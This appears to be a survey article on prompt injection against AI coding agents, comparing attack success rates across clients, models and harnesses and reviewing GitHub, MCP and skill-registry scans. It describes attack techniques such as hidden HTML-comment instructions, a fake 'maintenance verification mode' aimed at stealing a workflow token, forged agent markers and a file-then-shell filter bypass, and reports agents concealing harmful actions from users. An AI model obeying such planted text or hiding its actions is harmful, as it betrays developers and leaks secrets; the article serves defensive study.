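"Safe" means the attack failed, "partial" means it ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" means it finished undetected. Cline and Continue are coding assistants that run inside VS Code. Claude Desktop is a chat application, and Langflow is a visual tool for building AI programs.

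| Client and version | Model | Private files | Recording | Hidden link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, by default | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
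| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Huang and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated each attack, so their verdicts show what can happen in each client but not how often it happens. Some "safe" verdicts have little to do with security checks. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the hidden-link test because they run in a terminal, where the disguised link did not work.

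In other cases the protection came from the model. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue did not read the private files because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to, so a user who switched to another model might lose that protection. Five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and Cline and Gemini CLI checked them only partly. Cursor chose among several models, so its poor results could be due to the client, the models or both.

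The "unsafe" verdicts also need qualifying. Cursor read the private files after the user approved, but did not warn of the risk. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when the tester explicitly told them to. Still, the researchers' ranking of Cline as one of the two most secure clients is odd, since it ran an unknown script from the internet. They did not test Codex, whose MCP support was still limited, or GitHub Copilot.

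### Is it the model or the harness?

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a shell. Its 40 tasks cover general agent work, including fixing bugs, organising files and writing documentation. The researchers hid 56 attacks in places such as file contents, file names, settings and program output, and ran 26,220 trials without any added defence.

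The experiments measured success in two ways. In 19.6% of trials on average, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that the planted text had influenced what the agent did. Automatic checks found concrete evidence, such as an altered file or a connection to the attacker's address, in 15.4% of trials.

The judged rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Sonnet's figure is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short, and its rate was 11.4% by the automatic checks. Larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 had a judged rate of 26.3%, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 94.3% of its attacked runs, often while also carrying out the attacker's instructions, so the user might have seen nothing wrong.

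The average probably overstates how often these attacks would succeed in typical programming work. Attack success averaged between 7% and 15% on tasks classed as bug fixes, compared with 52% on technical writing.

The harness also makes a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. The remaining 78% is not a reliable estimate of the share of attacks that Claude Code and Codex stop, because some would probably have failed on a second try even in Mini-SWE-Agent. The researchers also did not retry attacks that had failed there, some of which might have worked in the new harness. In addition, GPT-4o-mini completed few of the tasks in either product, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the planted text.

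CIPR included a similar comparison, using runs with no added skills or rules. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

| Harness and model | Data stolen, all tasks | Data stolen, running tests | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 44.7% | 36.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code 2.1.12, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 0% |

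With the same model, Codex lost data about three times as often as OpenCode. This may be partly because Codex completed more of its tasks, which gave the planted code more chances to run. Claude Code completed none of its 610 tasks, which suggests a fault in the setup or the scoring, so its low theft rate is weak evidence that it resists the attack. The completion scores are doubtful anyway, because Zhu and colleagues give a second figure, 64.3%, for the same configuration of Codex and GPT-5.4.

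### Why the success rates differ

| Experiment | Planted material | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Instructions in a rules file | The agent ran a matching command | 41% to 84% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Code in a build or test file | A server received the data | 9% to 46% for Codex with GPT-5.4, by task |
| Huang and colleagues | Instructions in a tool description | The attack finished undetected | 5 of 28 verdicts "unsafe" |
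| Nguyen and colleagues | Instructions in files, settings and program output | A second model judged that the text had influenced the agent | 3% to 42%, by model |

Differences in how strictly success was measured explain little of the gap between 84% and 9%. About nine in ten of the successful AIShellJack attacks did everything intended, so a stricter count would lower 84% only to about 75%. Running a command is easier than stealing data, so a fairer comparison uses only the attacks that sent data out. Those worked 55.6% of the time in AIShellJack, not far above the 45.5% for running tests in CIPR.

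The location of the planted material probably explains more. The model receives a rules file in every session and normally takes instructions from it. A poisoned test does nothing until somebody runs it, and how likely the agent is to run it depends on the task.

The age of the models matters too, although these experiments can't show how much. AIShellJack used models from 2025, and later models have had more training against planted instructions. That training may not help against planted code, which contains no instructions for a model to resist. In CIPR, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4.

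Scoring by a second model adds some error. Human reviewers looked at 219 of the INFUSE runs, a sample weighted towards difficult cases. They found 60 in which the agent had followed the planted text, and GPT-4o-mini had missed 24 of them. Agents in INFUSE could therefore have followed planted text more often than the model's scores indicate.

AIShellJack, CIPR and INFUSE all let the agent run commands without approval. Requiring approval in AIShellJack would have given a developer a chance to reject a command that created a new user account. It would have helped much less in CIPR, where the developer would have seen only the familiar command for running the tests. A sandbox is better suited to the CIPR attack. Codex blocks network access by default, which should have stopped the planted code from sending anything out, so the 45.5% rate applies to people who have turned that protection off.

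### What laboratory setups leave out

The experiments estimate how likely an attack is to work once an agent encounters it. They don't measure how often developers come across poisoned projects, because every project tested was poisoned. Expected harm depends on both, so a 45% success rate could still mean little risk for a developer who works only on a company's own code.

The experiments also had no developer present. In practice, a developer might stop an agent that was behaving strangely, or might see a warning and disconnect the machine. Some developers leave agents running overnight, though, which is closer to the experimental conditions.

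The choice of attack can make agents look more or less vulnerable than they are. Researchers wrote these attacks themselves, and real ones may be cruder. Replaying attacks found on GitHub avoids that problem. But Liu and colleagues used plain language and did not try to hide their instructions, and some attackers would take more care.

CIPR measured only the theft of one file from an isolated container, so its success rates do not reflect how much more the same code could reach on a developer's laptop.

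## Repeated attacks on recent models, and comparison with other agents

An attacker whose first text fails can reword it and try again. In adaptive tests, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Results from such tests mean little without the number of attempts, because even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many tries.

### From one attempt to many

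Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once:

**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

Real results don't follow this formula closely. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in tests using a collection of 1,130 ready-made attacks, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with fifteen. The formula predicts 3.0% for fifteen attempts (1 − 0.998¹⁵). Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even a one-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

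The likely reason is that the attacks don't all have the same chance of working. The collection covers 28 scenarios, and a model can be weak in just one of them. Suppose Opus 5 followed 5.6% of attacks in one scenario and none in the other 27. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.2%. With fifteen attempts, at least one would succeed 58% of the time in the weak scenario and never in the others, for an average of 2.1%, close to the reported figure. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but a developer whose work resembles a weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the average.

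The same gap appears for other models in the card, and it is largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts, by the formula | Fifteen attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, built the collection with the UK and US government AI institutes and several model developers. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards. The fifteen attempts were fifteen texts from the collection, and nobody rewrote a text after Opus 5 refused it. An attacker who rewrote refused texts could achieve a success rate above 2.0%.

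### A public competition

The attacks in that collection came from contests in which people did rewrite their texts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools such as email or shopping services, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario began partway through a conversation and had one place where the contestant could insert text. In the coding scenarios, this was somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. For example, the contestant might have to make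 an agent that was fixing a bug insert a back door.

To win, a contestant had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. Contestants could read the conversation beforehand, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw the agent's response to each attempt. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for attacks limited to one turn of the conversation.

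| Type of agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% |
| Screen operation | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did best because their scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools, which may resemble the material in the models' safety training. Contestants also chose their own targets, so the three types of agent did not face equal effort or equally skilled attackers.

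Attack success rates varied more between models, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (another four belonged to a trial round) and Opus in 13. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants were not running out of attacks that worked.

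These rates count only attacks that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1% to 3% of attempts. The rates of harmful action are more relevant for an attacker who only needs to steal a key once, because the key is still stolen even if the agent reports it afterwards.

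The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model in the contest. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant one. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

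### Coding results for newer models

The models in the contest date from 2025. Gray Swan tests newer ones with Shade, a program that searches for attacks automatically and learns from its results, with some help from people. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the latest models in the same scenarios without adapting it to them. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 per model.

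In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, compared with 7.03% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But Shade's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

The later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is less encouraging. By then, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions of Shade, with and without probes, which are safeguards that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. All the models in this table used extended thinking, so they reasoned at length before acting.

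| Model | Older Shade | Older Shade, probes on | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, which makes the probes look more protective than they would be against an attacker who can keep trying. On Opus 5, the probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate from 91% to 18%, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. On Fable 5.1, the probes only reduced the number of scenarios with at least one success from 38 to 36. They would help most against an attacker who gets one or two attempts, or whose repeated failures someone notices.

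Fable 5.1's results depend heavily on which model answered, because Anthropic uses a separate classifier to detect hacking-related requests and divert them to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 in the test with the older Shade, and about 64% in the test with the stronger version. In the latter test, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the attacks, so every successful attack was on Opus 4.8.

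This is the card's best evidence of progress, but the classifier did not divert requests at random. It may have sent the attacks most likely to succeed to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 might have done worse if it had answered every request. Users get the combined system, including the diversions, so the 56.87% is what they would face without probes. A safeguard against one kind of misuse made another kind of attack easier, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

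Diversion also explains most of the rise in Opus 5's result with the older Shade, from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in the later card. It doesn't explain the 90.93%, because the stronger Shade also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Gray Swan also found that, in the earlier tests, runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. The later card corrects this for the models it covers.

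Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive", since Shade trained on the same scenarios used to score it. Real attackers don't know their target's setup, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Both limits are real, but they apply less to coding agents than to most others. Open-source projects and the main harnesses are available to anyone, so an attacker can practise on a private copy, where failures alert nobody. The attacker still lacks the developer's request and private settings.

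### Comparing companies

Anthropic's cards also compare its models with those of other companies, using Gray Swan's collection of ready-made attacks. The collection in the Fable 5.1 card has grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. For most of the others, the success rate was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested the public versions of the other companies' models, possibly with safeguards of their own, while the Claude models had no protection specific to prompt injection.

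PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses a different set of attacks, ranks Google first. It adds the attacks to office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and includes newer models.

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
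| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |

The margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so the test does not show which is more resistant. PromptArmor sells security services and built its attacks from methods its own researchers found, while Gray Swan's attacks came from contestants. Opus 5 does better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests, by a factor of ten in one and about three in the other. Neither comparison gives separate coding results for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so these rankings are not a reliable guide for a developer choosing between coding agents.

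### Coding agents and agents that use a screen

Types of agent are easier to compare within one company's tests. In July, Anthropic reported results for agents that write code, agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and agents that browse the web. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded without safeguards and, in brackets, the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking.

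| Model | Coding | Screen operation | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

Three of the four models were most vulnerable while browsing, even though attackers had only ten attempts per scenario there, compared with 200 in the other two areas. Mythos 5 resisted attacks very well while coding but poorly while browsing, so resistance in one setting does not guarantee it in another. However, the attacks differed between areas, and some of the gap may come from differences in their quality.

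The order seems reversed in the Fable 5.1 card. Fable 5.1 followed 9.26% of the older Shade's attacks in coding, 2.64% in browsing and 0.07% in screen operation. But Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of the coding requests and only about a tenth of the screen-operation requests, so those two figures mostly reflect different models. Anthropic has not published browsing or screen-operation results for an attacker strengthened comparably to the one that produced the 56.87% in coding.

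Gray Swan's ready-made attacks allow a fairer comparison. Within fifteen attempts, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of screen-operation cases, 0.3% of coding cases and 0.0% of tool-use cases. Opus 4.8 answered about half of the coding requests in this test too, but the success rate was about the same whichever model answered. Together with the competition results, this is good evidence that a coding agent is less likely than a screen-operating agent to follow a given injected instruction.

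The lower success rate of attacks on coding agents does not make these agents safer overall, because expected harm also depends on how often an agent is attacked and what it can reach. In the competition, an attempt on a tool-using agent was 1.9 times as likely to succeed as one on a coding agent. If everything else were equal, the coding agent would be the greater risk if a successful attack on it did more than 1.9 times as much harm. An attack on a coding agent that holds a key for publishing a popular package could easily do that much. An attack on one working in a disposable copy of a project probably would not, especially compared with an attack on a browsing agent that is signed in to its user's bank and email.

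These tests also leave out attacks that work without the agent following an injected instruction. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, for example, Codex lost data just by running a poisoned test. And since several coding tools now include a browser, the same agent may face the risks of both coding and browsing in one session.

The claim that coding agents are the most exposed therefore holds only if "exposed" includes what an attacker gains. If it means only the chance that the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, the evidence suggests the opposite.

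### Is training solving the problem?

There is a reasonable case that newer models are harder to attack. Opus 5 resisted the older Shade's coding attacks about twelve times as well as Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 followed none of the stronger attacks it received directly. Other companies' models have improved too. The competition's winning attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% of the time against GPT-6 Astra.

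Greater ability alone doesn't seem to make a model resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance, and with 13 models that link could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Improvement in resistance seems to depend more on how each company trains its models, so it could stall at a company that gives the problem less attention.

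Anthropic's most optimistic claim came from Boris Cherny, who said that training, probes and a classifier that checks the agent's actions could together bring the success rate of unfamiliar attacks close to zero. The evidence was the commissioned evaluation in which Claude Opus 5, in auto mode, resisted all 720 attempts. Trajectory Labs ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times.

After 720 failed attacks in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. That assumes the 720 results are independent. If the ten runs of each scenario nearly always end the same way, there are effectively 72 results, and the true rate could be as high as 4%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the testers did not include.

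In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, wunderwuzzi (2026), the researcher behind the Embrace The Red blog, built such an attack. The user only asked Claude Code to summarise a website, but the site led the agent to run the attacker's code. In a small number of trials with the same model and auto mode on, the attack worked 60% to 80% of the time.

The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured an average over many attacks, while wunderwuzzi measured one attack that had been refined until it worked. The average is a better guide to how often ordinary malicious text will succeed. The second result is more relevant to the risk from a capable attacker, who can reuse a successful text as often as they like.

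Reuse also makes a low average success rate a poor guide to the damage one text can do. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1% per attempt, a text that reached 10,000 agents would hijack ten on average. But when the competition's organisers repeated winning attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The average can therefore be low even if a few texts work on a large share of the agents that read them. One of those texts could hijack thousands of the 10,000 agents, while most others would hijack none.

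Developers can respond by detecting a successful attack text and training later models against it. Attackers then look for new texts that work, so Gray Swan keeps adding to its collection. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts was 2.0% on the first version of the collection and 4.8% on the next, which had nine more scenarios and 670 newly included attacks. Some of that increase may come from harder scenarios or from requests diverted to Opus 4.8, but it shows how quickly a reported rate can go out of date.

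Training has made attacks harder to develop, which may lead many attackers to choose another method. But it has not yet produced a coding agent that resists a well-prepared attacker with hundreds of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues recommend adding limits outside the model instead of relying on training alone. wunderwuzzi likewise advises running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring it, even when auto mode is on.

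## Measurements of what is in use

To estimate how often coding agents encounter attacks, researchers have searched public projects, MCP servers and skill registries for hostile text and exploitable flaws. They nearly always start with an automated scan, and the main figure they report depends heavily on how many of the scanner's warnings somebody then checked.

### Hidden text on GitHub

In the largest search, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) checked about 145 million items on GitHub for text that the site does not display to people but that an agent receives in full. The search covered every public issue and pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) created from June to September 2026, a partial archive of older items and comments, and the README files of two million popular projects.

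Nearly all the hidden text that concerned AI was in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that a browser doesn't show. The search of issues, pull requests and comments had five steps:

1. A program extracted the HTML comments from 142.7 million items and discarded routine markers left by GitHub apps. This left 4.9 million items with hidden text.
2. A fast language model picked out 34,448 that might be aimed at an AI agent.
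3. A stronger model, given more context, kept 13,141.
4. A program compared these with each project's templates, the forms that GitHub copies into new issues and pull requests. In 7,890 items, all the hidden text came from a template and not from the person who filed the item.
5. Reviewers read the remaining 5,251 and accepted 2,281.

A simpler keyword search failed when the researchers tried it on one month of data. They searched for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 123 matches that remained after they removed text from AI review tools and project owners, 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and others were security reports that quoted an attack, since programmers discuss prompt injection on GitHub far more often than they attempt it.

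The language models were unreliable too. Of the items that reached the reviewers, the stronger model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of them were attacks. The reviewers found 11 more that the model had put in another category. Without the manual review, the study would have reported more than twenty times as many attacks as the reviewers found.

| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
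|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | A note that one agent has claimed a task |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | An instruction to leave the human's section of a form alone |
| Attacks | 43 | An instruction to send out the agent's secrets |

README files contained four more attacks, but these used only two texts, each of which appeared in two copies of a project. Another 250,000 README files from newly created projects contained none. Normally only a project's maintainers write its README, so an attack there usually requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's users.

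### Whom the attackers targeted

The 43 attacks amount to one in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments, but the attackers did not choose their targets at random. Nineteen were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent the project ran, usually the one that sorts new issues. Nine named that agent's own tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's workflow files.

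One of those nine was issue 28575 in Google's Gemini CLI repository, google-gemini/gemini-cli. Maintainers saw an ordinary report of a crash involving API keys with special characters. In an HTML comment, the attacker invented a "maintenance verification mode" and told the agent that looks for duplicate issues to run a command. The command would have stored the workflow's GitHub token, in disguised form, under a harmless-looking name. Any later step that printed the stored value would have leaked it.

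Stealing secrets was the most common goal, with 19 attacks. Another 16 tried to use the agent for the attacker's benefit. One account filed 11 of those 16 in a single day, in its own projects, asking any agent that took on the work to star the projects and follow the account. The remaining eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example with a fake note that an issue had already passed review.

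Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and the typical account was almost three years old. Nakibly and Babo still counted these six as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. The census counts attempts and does not show whether any agent leaked its credentials.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Others had closed the issue, but an agent can still read a closed issue.

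### Markers that anyone can copy

Two thirds of the findings were notes that projects leave for their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. If another agent claimed the task first, it leaves the task alone.

Anyone who can comment on the thread can post the same kind of marker. If the program reading the markers doesn't check who wrote them, an outsider's marker works as well as a genuine one. A false marker might only delay some work, but 47 markers in ten projects recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. An attacker who forged one of those might get a malicious change into the project.

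Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the projects check who wrote a marker, and they found no attack that copied a real marker. The opportunity for such attacks is growing, though, because the rate of these coordination notes rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September.

### Would the attacks have worked?

The researchers replayed all 43 attacks against five models. Each model received a short description of its job, such as sorting issues, and fake tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. The researchers also ran every item with the HTML comments removed, to check that the hidden text was the cause of any harmful action.

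GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast OpenAI model, carried out eight of the attacks (19%) in full or in part. GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude models carried out none. When the comments were removed, no model took any of the attackers' actions.

With zero successes in 43 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. That limit should be somewhat higher because 11 of the attacks used the same bait. Each model gave only one response, so the test could not follow an attack that needed several steps. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which stopped the attack but also left the legitimate task undone.

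Luna's result may be the most relevant to real projects, because they are likely to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that runs on every new issue. Luna followed the attacker's instructions in half of the attempts to forge a verdict but in only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Adding a label is part of a sorting agent's normal work, which may make a forged verdict harder for the model to recognise.

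### Do 43% of MCP servers allow command injection?

Articles often say that 43% of MCP servers have command injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a shell command. The figure appears to come from *MCP Servers* (2025), a blog post by the security-testing company Equixly. Equixly spent a month testing "some of the most popular" servers, but did not say how many or which ones.

The post lists command injection at 43%, unrestricted fetching of web addresses at 30%, access to files outside the intended folder at 22% and other problems at 5%. These figures add up to 100% and appear under the heading "Vulnerability Distribution", so they may be shares of the flaws found. However, the post describes the 43% as a share of "tested implementations". If the figures are shares of flaws, the post doesn't show how many servers had command injection.

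As other sources repeated the 43% figure, they described its sample differently. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (July 2025) gave it alongside a mention of an analysis of "thousands of MCP servers". InfoQ's *A Security Nightmare* (August 2025) credited that analysis to Docker and applied the 43% to MCP tools instead of servers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributed the figure to an academic preprint on hundreds of servers.

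A much larger check suggests that the true share is far lower. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent examine more than 19,000 open-source MCP server projects. The agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers took a random sample of 2,287, had a different model discard the weak ones, and checked the remaining 438 by hand. They confirmed 93, about 4% of the sample.

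From this they estimate that 3.1% to 8.6% of the projects contain an exploitable flaw. But the 4% is a share of reported flaws, and they applied it to the number of projects. Applying it to 15,000 reports gives about 610 genuine flaws, in at most 3.2% of projects. That share could rise to about 5% if the second model wrongly discarded as many flaws as the researchers allow for. Only 22.5% of the confirmed flaws let an attacker run code, so on these numbers roughly 1% of projects would have such a flaw.

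Servers reachable over the internet may be worse. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports 38 command-injection findings across 414 such servers in July 2026, so at most 9% of them had one. The company Island scanned 33,563 server builds and found that 36% matched a rule it prioritised for review, according to *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026). Island did not present these matches as confirmed vulnerabilities.

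### Flaws that appear when tools are combined

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Its program, SCAN-MCP, finds the code behind each tool. A language model then proposes ways an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, and fixed checks discard implausible proposals. The program also looks for harmful combinations of tools on the same server.

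One server had a shell tool that refused to run dangerous commands and another tool that wrote files. An attacker could use the file tool to write a script containing a forbidden command, then ask the shell tool to run the script. The shell tool checked only the text of the request, much like the shell allowlists that failed in Li's tests.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 31% of them about combinations. To measure its accuracy, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce every report about them in an isolated virtual machine. They also ran other scanners on the same servers.

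| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 (83%) |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 (51%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 (37%) |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 (19%) |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 |

SCAN-MCP raised the fewest false alarms among the scanners that found anything, but it missed at least 29% of the single-tool flaws present. That minimum is based on 43 genuine flaws that Tencent's scanner found and SCAN-MCP did not report.

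Zha and colleagues warn that the 27,123 reports do not measure how common vulnerabilities are. Multiplying the total by 83% would not fix this, because the sampled servers averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 in the full collection, and may not represent the servers with the most reports.

Different definitions probably explain part of the large gap between the 83% confirmed here and the 4% in Oliveira and Fiser's study. Zha and colleagues counted a flaw if someone able to call the server's tools could cause the harmful effect, as with a server whose tool runs any shell command it receives. Oliveira and Fiser rejected many findings in which the attacker would first need direct access or the server already allowed the same operation elsewhere.

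The stricter definition is closer to the added risk for a coding agent with an unrestricted shell, because an attacker gains little from another way to run commands. The attacker gains more if the agent's shell is sandboxed and the MCP server is not.

### Skills and the scanners that judge them

Surveys of skills have the same problem with unchecked warnings. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk, using language models and fixed rules. The scanner gave 534 skills (13.4%) at least one critical warning, for hidden instructions, malicious code or a suspicious download. The researchers checked by hand and confirmed that 76 skills (1.9% of the total) were malicious, but they did not have time to check every warning, so the true share could be higher.

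Later work often repeats the 13.4% figure without this distinction. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that this share of skills "contained critical security issues". The most common critical warning was for a suspicious download, which might be malware or just a program from an unfamiliar source.

Snyk reports that its critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most used skills on the marketplace skills.sh. Both tests were easy. The malicious skills came from those the scanner had already flagged, so the test left out any it had missed. The most used skills are less likely to look suspicious than the obscure ones that make up most of a registry.

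Other scanners flag harmless skills much more often. In a test reported by *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. If a registry had 1,000 skills and 20 were malicious, a scanner with those rates would flag about 18 malicious skills and 539 harmless ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

This helps explain why marketplaces' own scanners flag such different shares of skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanners classified 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub (the registry for OpenClaw), 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. It then compares flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them, to see whether the project explained the suspicious behaviour. Of 2,887 combinations of skill and project, only 15 (0.52%) still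 looked suspicious.

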